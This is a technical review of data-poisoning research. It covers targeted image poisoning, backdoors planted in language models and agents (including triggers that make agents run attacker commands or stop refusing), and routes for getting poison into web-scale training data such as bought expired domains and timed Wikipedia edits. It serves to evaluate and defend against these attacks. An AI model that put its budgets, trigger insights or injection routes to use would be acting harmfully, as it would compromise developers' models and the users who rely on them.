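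The standard errors that Geiping and colleagues report are consistent with this. Their 32.5% success rate against networks trained with augmentation has a standard error of 12.3 points. Eighty independent trials would have given 5.2 points, so the 80 trainings provided only about as much information as 15 independent ones. The success rate rose to 91% when the attacker also used augmentation, an increase far too large to be chance. On a six-layer network, however, gradient matching reached 86% and the Bullseye Polytope objective 79%, with standard errors of 9 and 8 points, so the difference does not establish which is better.

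Running two attacks on the same targets gives a more precise comparison. Miller recommends subtracting the results case by case, because a case that is easy for one method tends to be easy for the other, and the shared difficulty cancels out. If each attack has a standard error of 5 points and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 7.1 points to 5. Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark would allow this because it tests every attack on the same 100 combinations of images, but their tables give a separate error for each attack rather than the error of the difference.

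Evaluations of language models have the same weakness. On one reading test, where several questions shared each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding from the same year that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, addresses this with statistical methods that are all decades old.

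### Easy and hard targets

The choice of classes can also shift an average. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that feature collision did 12 points worse on one of its original class pairs than on random pairs. Aghakhani and colleagues tested Bullseye Polytope on all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with five targets for each pair. It succeeded 40.83% of the time on average, compared with 47.25% for the frog-to-ship pair that they and Zhu's group normally used. The frog-to-ship test had 50 targets, so a gap of that size could be due to chance.

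Individual images differ much more. In *Not All Samples Are Equal*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used white-box gradient matching to target the first 100 aeroplane images in the CIFAR-10 test set. (The September 2026 revision is titled *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*) They tried to get each image classified as each of the nine wrong labels, and trained eight victims with different starting weights for each of the 900 image-label pairs.

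The average success rate was 78.94%, but few pairs were close to it. The attack succeeded in all eight trainings for 58.67% of the pairs and in three or fewer for 17.44%. Luck cannot explain this spread. If every pair had the same 78.94% chance of success in each training, the attack would have succeeded in all eight for only about 15% of pairs and in three or fewer for about 1%.

### Predicting which targets are hard

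Xu and colleagues looked for ways to predict this difficulty without running any attack. They expected an image that clean networks classify easily to be hard to poison. Their first score, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), therefore measures how often clean networks get the target right over the whole course of training. With $M$ trainings from different starting weights, each lasting $N$ passes through the data,

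$$\text{EPA} = \frac{\#\{(m,n) : \hat{y}_{m,n} = y_t\}}{MN}$$

where $\hat{y}_{m,n}$ is the label that the network from training $m$ gives the target $x_t$ after pass $n$, and $y_t$ is the true label. The sign $\#$ counts the cases in which the two agree. The second score, the dominant prediction score (DPS), is for cases where nobody knows the true label. It replaces $y_t$ with whichever label the networks gave most often:

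$$\text{DPS} = \max_{y}\; \frac{\#\{(m,n) : \hat{y}_{m,n} = y\}}{MN}$$

Among the fifth of test images with the highest DPS, the most frequent label was the true one 99.55% of the time.

Neither score takes account of which wrong label the attacker wants. The poisoning distance does. It starts from a clean network with weights $w_c$ and finds the smallest single training step that makes the network give the target the attacker's label $y_p$:

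$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x_t;\, w_c - \eta g) = y_p\}, \qquad g = \nabla_w L(x_t, y_p;\, w_c)$$

Here $f$ is the label the network gives. A larger $\delta$ should mean a harder attack. Anyone with the weights can calculate $\delta$ without the training data, and calculating it for all nine wrong labels takes about 1.3 seconds.

The last measure, $\tau$, is a lower bound on the poisoning rate. Let $w_p = w_c - \delta g$ be the weights after that single step. Training can settle at $w_p$ only if the poison cancels the pull of the clean data away from it. A theorem that three of the same researchers published in 2023 limits how much each poison example can contribute, so the poisoning rate $\varepsilon$ must satisfy

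$$\varepsilon \ge \tau = \max\left\{\frac{\langle w_p,\, g(D_c)\rangle}{W\big((c-1)/e\big)},\; 0\right\}$$

Here $g(D_c)$ is the average gradient of the clean data at $w_p$, $c$ is the number of classes, and $W$ is the Lambert function, defined by $W(z)e^{W(z)} = z$. With ten classes, the denominator is about 1.1. The bound applies only to the weights $w_p$. Many other sets of weights would also misclassify the target, and an attacker might reach one of them with less poison. So $\tau$ can help rank targets, but it does not guarantee that an attack below that rate will fail.

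To test EPA, Xu and colleagues took the 50 images with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest from each CIFAR-10 class and attacked them all in a total of 72,000 runs. For aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA images and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones. The trained network's final confidence in the true label could not replace EPA as a measure of vulnerability. In one test that aimed to have aeroplanes classified as birds, a group with slightly higher confidence but lower EPA was about twice as easy to poison.

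Comparing the two extremes makes a score look more predictive than it is for ordinary images. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, so EPA accounted for about 2% of the variation. For DPS it was −0.095, which could be due to chance in a sample of 200. Both scores predicted the success of Bullseye Polytope much better, with correlations of −0.511 for EPA and −0.390 for DPS. For gradient matching, neither score predicts much about a typical image, although Xu and colleagues call DPS a reliable substitute for EPA.

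EPA failed to predict which images were easy to attack on TinyImageNet. The images with the lowest scores should have been the easiest for gradient matching, but they were the hardest. Its success rates on them were 25% and 53% for two attacker labels, compared with 66% and 78% on the highest-scoring images. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks' predictions were erratic during training because there were too few training images per class. Chance may also have contributed, as all the success rates in this test are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each group contained just four images with eight trainings each.

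The two measures that depend on the attacker's label, $\delta$ and $\tau$, also had mixed results. For each class, Xu and colleagues compared the hardest wrong label to achieve with the easiest. Both measures ranked the two labels correctly for eight of the ten classes. The differences were small compared with the variation between images. For aeroplanes, $\delta$ averaged 0.119 (standard deviation 0.042) for the hardest label and 0.105 (standard deviation 0.030) for the easiest. Among images with similar EPA, though, sorting by $\delta$ or $\tau$ separated easy targets from hard ones better than sorting by EPA again.

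### Whose worst case?

Xu and colleagues recommend reporting success on the hardest targets, those with the highest EPA, instead of an average over random ones. They call this the worst case and argue that averages overstate what attacks can achieve. The hardest targets are a good test of an attack method because they show whether the attacker can make the model misclassify any image they like. Choosing them by EPA is also statistically sound, because EPA identifies them before anyone sees an attack result. Selecting them afterwards would exaggerate the difficulty, since even among 900 equally vulnerable pairs with eight trainings each, the worst pair would probably show only two successes by chance.

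However, the defender's worst case is the easiest target, because an attacker who has a choice will pick it. The attacker may also have a choice of labels. For birds, the attack succeeded 84% of the time with the easiest wrong label and 60% with the hardest, so an attacker who would accept any mistake does better than an average over labels suggests. Xu and colleagues do advise defenders to protect low-EPA images first, but a paper that reported only the hardest targets would make a system look safer than it is.

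The average over random targets is still useful because it estimates how often an attack would work on a target chosen without regard to difficulty. An attacker who wants one particular face or bag misclassified, and cannot swap it for another, is close to this position. The share of targets on which the attack nearly always works, such as the 58.67% above, estimates how much of a system's input is exposed, which a defender cannot learn from the average or the extremes.

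A clean model already gives some of the easiest targets the attacker's label. This happened in 1,135 of 9,000 pairs, which Xu and colleagues removed before comparing labels. Any success rate for easy targets should therefore be reported with the clean model's error rate. But these errors do not explain the whole difference between easy and hard targets. In the transfer-learning tests, Xu and colleagues used only images that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. Bullseye Polytope still succeeded on 94.7% of the low-EPA images and 49.8% of the high-EPA ones, while feature collision succeeded on 28.4% and 1.2%, respectively.

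Adding more poison helped only a little with the hard targets. In a small test with ten images of each kind, raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% increased gradient matching's success on high-EPA images from 64% to 73%. On low-EPA images, it succeeded 70% of the time with 0.1% poison. All these results assume an attacker who knows the victim's architecture and training scheme. A black-box attacker could compute EPA on surrogates, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether images that are easy to poison on one architecture are also easy to poison on another.

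### One object, many photographs

In the tests so far, the target is one exact image that the attacker has while making the poison. A luggage scanner or street camera will take a new picture. Schwarzschild and colleagues only roughly imitated this with their mirrored-image test.

Chen, Dutta and colleagues (2024) present *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?* as the first work to explore this problem, although Aghakhani and colleagues had already tested their attack on unseen views of cars in 2020. A later version of the 2024 paper uses the same photographs as the 2020 study, which show 20 cars from all sides, with about 100 photographs of each. The attacker gets ten views of a car, and the experimenters test the poisoned model on the rest.

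Their attack modifies gradient matching, which considers only the direction of the poison's gradient. Let $g_p$ be the average gradient of the poison and $g_t$ the average gradient for giving the known views the false label. The attacker minimises

$$D = \|g_p - g_t\|^2 \cdot \big(1 - \cos(g_p, g_t)\big)$$

The first factor also accounts for gradient length. A clean network would have to change a lot to accept the false label, so $g_t$ is long, while the gradient of correctly labelled poison tends to be short. Lengthening the poison gradient makes each training step move the weights further in the attacker's direction. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a single small step and equally good alignment, a longer poison gradient lowers the attacker's loss more on every view whose gradient is close enough to $g_t$.

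With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a perturbation bound of 16, the new attack succeeded on 76% to 90% of unseen views, depending on the network. Clean networks gave the false label at most 1.11% of the time. The average over four networks was 83.2%, 19.49 points higher than with matching direction alone. Much of that gain came from one small network, where the rate rose from 30% to 76%. The average gain on the other three was about 11 points.

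Those rates are for an attacker who knows the victim's architecture. The table shows the rates, in per cent, when the surrogate and the victim had different architectures. LeViT is a newer kind of network that includes attention layers, which large language models are built on.

| Surrogate | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim | LeViT victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90 | 41 | 17 | 10 |
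| MobileNetV2 | 61 | 82 | 31 | 16 |
| VGG11 | 80 | 74 | 84 | 61 |
| LeViT | 33 | 14 | 57 | 82 |

Chen and colleagues report an average success rate of 71.89% on unfamiliar architectures in their main text, but they chose VGG11 as the surrogate because it transferred best. The average over all twelve mismatched pairs of surrogate and target is 41%. An attacker could find that VGG11 transfers best by testing their own networks against one another, so the higher figure is not unrealistic, but it depends on a good choice of surrogate.

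Success also depended on the victim's training recipe. When the attacker prepared for augmentation and the victim did not use it, success on ResNet-18 fell from 90% to 34%. Compressing all the training images as JPEG files reduced success to 0.07%, though the network's ordinary accuracy also fell, from 92% to 84%.

These results make it harder to dismiss targeted poisoning because an attacker cannot know the exact photograph in advance. They are weaker evidence that the attack would work on objects in the street, because the photographs vary little apart from the angle. If the ten known views are evenly spaced, no test photograph is more than about 18 degrees from one the attacker has. Chen and colleagues therefore photographed five more objects, including a cup and a keyboard, in two scenes with different lighting. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a bound of 8, their attack succeeded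 on 54.92% of the unseen photographs. But the attacker already had ten photographs of the object from each scene, so the test did not include an unfamiliar place. With only five objects, the standard error could be as large as 22 points. On the full ImageNet, the success rates were 99.21% for the cars and 100% for the new objects, each from a single trial.

An attacker also cannot easily make up for missing photographs by editing the ones they have. When Chen and colleagues applied ordinary augmentation to the target pictures while crafting poison with standard gradient matching, the success rate fell. They think the augmentation diverted part of the poison's effect to digital variations that do not occur in real photographs.

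Averaging over views also hides whether an attack's failures are spread across all the poisoned models or concentrated in a few. A 90% success rate could mean that every poisoned model misclassifies the car from nine angles in ten, or that nine models in ten misclassify it from every angle and the tenth never does. Either way, the attack has a 90% chance of working on a single picture. The difference matters when a camera takes many pictures as the car drives past. If the system goes by the majority, the first kind of attack would nearly always succeed, while the second would still fail one time in ten. If one correct recognition is enough to raise an alarm, the first would usually fail and the second would still work nine times in ten.

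## Is the attacker's budget a percentage or a number of examples?

Papers on poisoning usually state the attacker's budget as a poisoning rate, and comparisons between attacks often assume that 1% means the same thing in a small dataset as in a large one. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this assumption. They kept the rate at 1% while enlarging the training set from 500 CIFAR-10 images to all 50,000, so the number of poisoned images grew from 5 to 500. Each attack otherwise kept its original settings. These are the success rates in per cent:

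| Training images | Poisoned images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 46 | 100 | 6 | 26 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 67 | 98 | 2 | 43 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 72 | 82 | 4 | 55 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 76 | 76 | 4 | 56 |
| 30,000 | 300 | 72 | 55 | 30 | 59 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78 | 26 | 92 | 53 |

The polytope attack did far better than feature collision on the smallest dataset and far worse on the largest. The clean-label backdoor hardly ever worked with 200 poisoned images or fewer, but nearly always with 500. Most of these figures come from about 50 trials, so the small differences mean little, but chance cannot explain the large ones. A paper that tested only one dataset size could have ranked either the polytope attack or feature collision above the other, depending on the size it used.

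Stating the budget as a number of poisoned images instead of a percentage would not have solved the problem for these attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the 1% test in their transfer-learning benchmark, where they had also varied the number of poisons among a fixed total of 2,500 images. Comparing the two experiments shows how well the same number of poisons works when there is more clean data. The success rates, in per cent, are for an attacker who knows the network.

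| Poisoned images | Feature collision, 1% rate | Feature collision, 2,500 images | Convex polytope, 1% rate | Convex polytope, 2,500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 23 | 19 | 24 |
| 100 | 23 | 59 | 19 | 38 |
| 250 | 14 | 93 | 2 | 49 |

With 250 poisons, feature collision succeeded 93% of the time in a dataset of 2,500 images but only 14% of the time in one of 25,000. In the smaller dataset, those poisons replaced all the clean images of one class. With 100 poisons, 150 clean images of that class remained, and the extra clean data in the larger dataset still reduced success from 59% to 23%.

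### Why budgets were percentages

Percentages suit the usual assumption that the attacker is an outsider. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the field's focus on poisoning rates of 5% or less to the black-box threat model, in which the attacker influences only a small part of the data and has to avoid the developer's notice. Theoretical work often uses rates too, as in Xu and colleagues' lower bound.

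A percentage is ambiguous unless the paper says what it is a percentage of. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names, the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results, depending on the class. Someone who altered 10% of one class would control 1% of a dataset with ten equal classes, but only 0.01% of one with 1,000 equal classes, roughly the case for ImageNet.

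For language models, fixed percentages soon become implausible. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needs a fixed share of it must write more documents for each new generation. Earlier experiments on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. If success depended on that share, large models would be harder to poison than small ones simply because they are trained on more text.

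### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents when the training set is larger. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents with three random seeds.

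They chose a harmless backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To detect it, they measured perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable. For a text of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model assigns to each token, given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 options. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, and considered the attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

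The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares this total with the size of each model's standard training set and gives the number of such documents needed to reach the older figure of 0.1%.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
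| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

For the largest model, the older assumption would have given the attacker about 600 times as many documents as this backdoor needed.

Model size and the amount of text grew together in most of these runs. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have cancelled out a real diluting effect of the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the usual text make this less likely, because a fourfold difference in clean text at the same model size had little effect.

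Souly and colleagues then tested a second backdoor, which switches the model's output from English to German. To save computing, they resumed training from saved copies of Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The amount of earlier clean training made little difference, as copies saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches all learned the backdoor from about four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples.

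Four of these batches contain about 4,100 examples, far more than 250. Part of the difference may come from concentrating the poison in so few batches, since the model needed more poisoned examples when they made up a larger share of each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor requires a certain number of separate weight updates. If so, 250 documents spread over 250 batches would have more effect than 250 in one batch, and a count alone would not fully describe the attacker's budget.

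### The same test in fine-tuning

The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted this formula to the results:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

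Here ASR is the attack success rate, $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. As $\beta$ grows, $0.86^{\beta}$ quickly approaches zero, and $n$ raised to a power near zero is close to 1 even when $n$ is large. By the formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so the poisoning rate falls from 3% to 0.034% while the count hardly changes. Other formulas would fit the same results, so the weak dependence on $n$ is more reliable than the exact numbers.

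These counts leave out other examples that help the attack. For every poisoned example, the experimenters added a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. These additions teach the model to comply only when the trigger is present, but an outside attacker cannot be sure that the developer's data will contain such examples in the same proportion.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave a similar result. The language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed an 80% success rate, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, had a much greater effect than dataset size. When Souly and colleagues reduced it to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number of examples needed rose from 20 to 90. A black-box attacker does not know the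 learning rate, so they cannot calculate the required number in advance.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the success rate declined slowly over at least 1,700 more training steps, at a speed that depended on how the experimenters had mixed in the poison. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 later clean examples brought the success rate close to zero. Examples that contradicted the backdoor worked faster. In GPT-3.5, 50 to 100 German questions with English answers weakened the language-switching backdoor considerably. Clean training had less chance to weaken the backdoor in the main experiment, because the 250 poisoned documents were placed at random and kept appearing until near the end of training.

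The main result has other limits. It covers simple behaviours in models with at most 13 billion parameters, and developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues also put the documents into the training data themselves, so 250 is the number of documents that must reach the training data, and an attacker might have to post many more to get that many in. The 72 models did not go through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

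### Other behaviours need other numbers

Most later experiments find that the number of poisoned examples matters, but they differ on how many are needed. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples, using poisoned examples that taught the model to agree to requests but contained no harmful text. Attack success levelled off at about 50 poisoned examples in Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, largely regardless of dataset size. GPT-3.5 learned to express agreement but usually stopped without producing anything harmful. Enough poisoned examples can therefore teach a model the trained response without achieving the attacker's goal.

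A more complicated behaviour took many more examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent take an extra action the user did not request. It varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 fine-tuning runs. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor worked, and their share of the data showed no consistent relationship with success. The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the dataset.

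Near the threshold, results depended heavily on the random seed. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The evidence against dilution is also weaker than in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, because the largest clean dataset was only four times the size of the smallest.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most reason to doubt that the figure of 250 documents is general. Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models on clean data to work as agents, and measured whether a trigger made the models run a command chosen by the attacker. Each model was pretrained on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiments 0.1% of these, or about 100 million tokens, were poison, which is roughly 240 times as many tokens as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

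| Parameters | Success with a trigger that can occur naturally | Success with a rare string as the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates favour the attacker, because an attack counts as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. Even so, the rare trigger seldom worked. Hu and colleagues also tried a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 250-document budget. They emphasise that the attack's success rate on the largest model stayed above zero, but this is a much weaker result than a backdoor that works reliably.

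The three models were trained on the same amounts of poison and clean text, so the larger ones were easier to poison with a fixed budget. If this holds for other behaviours, the number of documents an attacker needs could fall as models grow. But *ToxScreen* (2026) found no such regular pattern when it compared several backdoors across models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that causes misclassification worked almost every time in models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters but no more than 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. The same Llama model was the most susceptible to a backdoor that stops models from refusing requests.

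### When the percentage does matter

None of these experiments was about lowering the general quality of a model, and there the poisoning rate is a more natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing gibberish or unexpected changes of language. They compared each one with a clean model that had the same design and training schedule. Their measure of damage is the relative increase in perplexity on ordinary text, which approximately follows a power law:

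$$\Delta(r) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(r)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C r^{a}$$

$P$ is perplexity on clean held-out text, $r$ is the share of training tokens that are poison, and $C$ and $a$ are fitted constants. Both changed during training, and at the end of the planned training they were larger for larger models.

A larger $C$ makes a model more sensitive to poison, but a larger $a$ makes the damage shrink faster as the poisoning rate falls. In an invented example, a small model has $C = 1$ and $a = 1$, and a large one has $C = 2$ and $a = 1.2$. At a rate of 10%, perplexity rises by 10% in the small model and by about 13% in the large one. At a rate of 0.1%, it rises by 0.1% in the small model and only 0.05% in the large one. The finding that sensitivity grows with model size therefore may not hold at the tiny rates used in backdoor research. Halder and colleagues used higher rates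 than those studies because they were interested in overall damage, and they say that very low rates need more experiments.

The fitted exponents also conflict with what a simple calculation predicts. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that minimise the loss on clean data. If the loss changes smoothly with the poisoning rate, a little poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to $r$, and the damage is

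$$\theta_r - \theta_0 \approx -r H^{-1} g, \qquad \Delta(r) \approx \frac{r^2}{2}\, g^\top H^{-1} G H^{-1} g$$

Here $g$ is the difference between the poison's gradient and the clean gradient, and $H$ and $G$ describe how sharply the training loss and the test loss curve around $\theta_0$. The formula has no term proportional to $r$ because the loss is flat at its minimum. The exponent should therefore be 2, so halving the poison should reduce the damage to a quarter, but the measured exponents were not whole numbers.

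Halder and colleagues suggest that rare but informative examples cause the discrepancy. They prove that such examples can produce fractional exponents in a simplified regression model, where the exponent also depends on how much clean data there is for each feature. One poisoned example can dominate what the model learns about a feature that appears in only a few clean examples, but the clean data dilute the poison when every feature appears in many clean examples. They hypothesise that this explanation extends to real language models.

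### Which clean data dilute the poison?

That distinction suggests why a backdoor can depend on a count while general quality depends on a rate. Suppose a trigger phrase appears in 250 poisoned documents and in $m$ clean ones. Among all the documents that contain the phrase, the share of poison is

$$\frac{250}{250 + m}$$

For a phrase that nobody else uses, $m$ is zero and the share is 100%, whether the training set has 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. The extra clean documents in the larger set contain no examples of the phrase followed by normal text, so they do little to counteract the backdoor. The model's general quality depends on all the text, and 250 documents are a tiny part of it. Souly and colleagues' results fit this account. One of their poisoned Pythia models scored within about one percentage point of the clean model on each of eight standard tests.

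The number of poisoned documents should matter less if the trigger is a common phrase. If the phrase appears in 1,000 clean documents, 250 poisoned ones make up 20% of the documents containing it. In a collection 20 times as large, the phrase would appear in about 20,000 clean documents, and the poisoned share would fall to 1.2%. The attacker would probably need more poisoned documents to have the same effect.

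Targeted attacks on images have the same difficulty. This is because the target carries no unusual mark and, as Aghakhani and colleagues found, similar clean images help keep it in its proper class. A larger dataset contains more of these images, which would explain why feature collision was so much weaker in the larger datasets with the same number of poisons.

However, clean data can also help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor when the training set also contains clean examples that contrast with them. They saw this in two small language models and a handwritten-digit classifier. The effect was strongest when the clean examples resembled the poisoned ones but lacked both the trigger and the unwanted behaviour.

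Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. If the trigger is present in every example of a task, the training data do not determine whether the behaviour is tied to the trigger or to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger settle this. The attack still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and unrelated clean data generally had a weaker effect or none.

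The finding comes from fine-tuning, and nobody has shown that it applies to pretraining on web text. It also differs from most earlier results. Some of the studies that Clarke and colleagues review found that clean data made no difference, and others found that it weakened the poison. In one of the studies where it weakened the poison, a backdoor planted through people's ratings of a model's answers failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data alone could still underestimate its effect, which may appear only after the batch is mixed with the rest of the training set.

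### What a paper should report about the budget

A paper should give the number of poisoned examples and the size of the whole training set, so that readers can work out the rate. For text it should also give the number of poisoned tokens, since documents vary in length. The number of clean examples that belong to the affected class or contain the trigger is just as important, because those are most likely to counteract the poison. If the experimenters add contrasting examples to make a backdoor specific to its trigger, the paper should count them separately and say whether the attacker has to supply them.

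Readers also need to know how often the model trains on each poisoned example. In the from-scratch benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, the network goes through the data 200 times, so 500 poisoned images amount to 100,000 exposures. Souly and colleagues' Llama models trained on each fine-tuning example once. Readers need the learning rate and the spread of poison over the training run too, since both changed the number of poisoned examples an attack needed.

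Testing one successful budget reveals little about how much poison is necessary. Souly and colleagues' backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250, so its threshold lies somewhere between the two. To find out whether the threshold is a count or a percentage, an experimenter needs to test at least two dataset sizes with the same number of poisoned examples. If the experimenter increases the clean data and the poison together, as in a test at a fixed 1%, their effects can't be separated.

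## Does poison put on the web reach the training data and keep its effect?

Souly and colleagues inserted their 250 poisoned documents directly into the training data, as most other experimenters do. An outsider can't do that, and must first get the poison onto a page that a crawler, the program that collects pages for a dataset, will visit. Software then extracts the text from the page's code and removes menus and other unwanted material. Filters discard pages that look like spam, are in the wrong language or score badly for quality, and some developers have a language model rewrite what is left. After training a model on the result, the developer trains it further to turn it into an assistant, which may weaken the poison's effect.

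Inclusion probability is the chance that content placed at a public source ends up in the final training set. If it is 1%, an attacker who needs 250 documents in the training set has to place about 25,000.

### Datasets that anyone could alter

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could get material into a large dataset. Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed this was possible. Many image collections are too large or legally too risky to distribute as files, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures. A picture may change between being listed and being downloaded. Some of the addresses had also lapsed and could be bought. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular collections.

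To test whether such small shares matter, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. They kept the original captions because an attacker could not change them. The model gave a chosen image the attacker's label 60% of the time, but this figure is rough because the test used only ten labels. In a second test, the poison made a safety filter flag a chosen harmless image more than 90% of the time.

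Text datasets often include Wikipedia, which publishes regular copies of all its articles. If a false edit is present when the copy is made, it stays in the copy even if an editor removes it from the live site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in this way. Their estimates for the other languages they studied ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They call the English figure conservative, and its timing assumptions are cautious. But it leaves out bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, which they say would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure.

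How much this matters also depends on how much of the training data comes from Wikipedia. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) estimated that Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for OLMo, an open language model, and that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the whole. In Dolma 3, a newer collection for the same family of models, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents, so poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would affect about 0.004% of the collection. The two Wikipedia shares may not measure the same thing, but the proportion of training data that an attacker could poison through Wikipedia seems to have become much smaller.

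Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used these weaknesses. They searched two image collections for web addresses where both the owner and the pictures had changed, and the only match was a site whose new owner showed advertisements.

They also warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied. Six of these datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes in any way. The most popular download tool can check the hashes, which stops the attack for anyone who turns the check on. However, the check also rejects many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original files. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for innocent reasons such as resizing. Three datasets released after the warning had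 no hashes. Hashes also cannot help if an image was already poisoned when the maintainer first listed it.

Carlini and colleagues recommended copying Wikipedia's articles in random order, or holding each copy back until editors have had time to correct it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the copying process.

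### Measuring the chance of inclusion

Wikipedia and lists of image addresses are special cases, since an attacker knows in advance that they will be in the dataset. Most text for language models comes from general crawls of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate the inclusion probability for this kind of data. They applied it to the public comments that many websites display under their articles, and split the probability into three factors:

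$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured})$$

A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it. The text is captured if it remains after the crawler saves the page and software extracts the words. Graf and colleagues tested each stage on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages, using the software behind Dolma 3. They replaced existing comments in their saved copies with short questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average, and posted nothing on real sites.

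| Stage | Measurement | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Injectable | pages with a comment system, among 181,857 | 3.4% |
| Captured | planted comments still present after text extraction | 71.9% |
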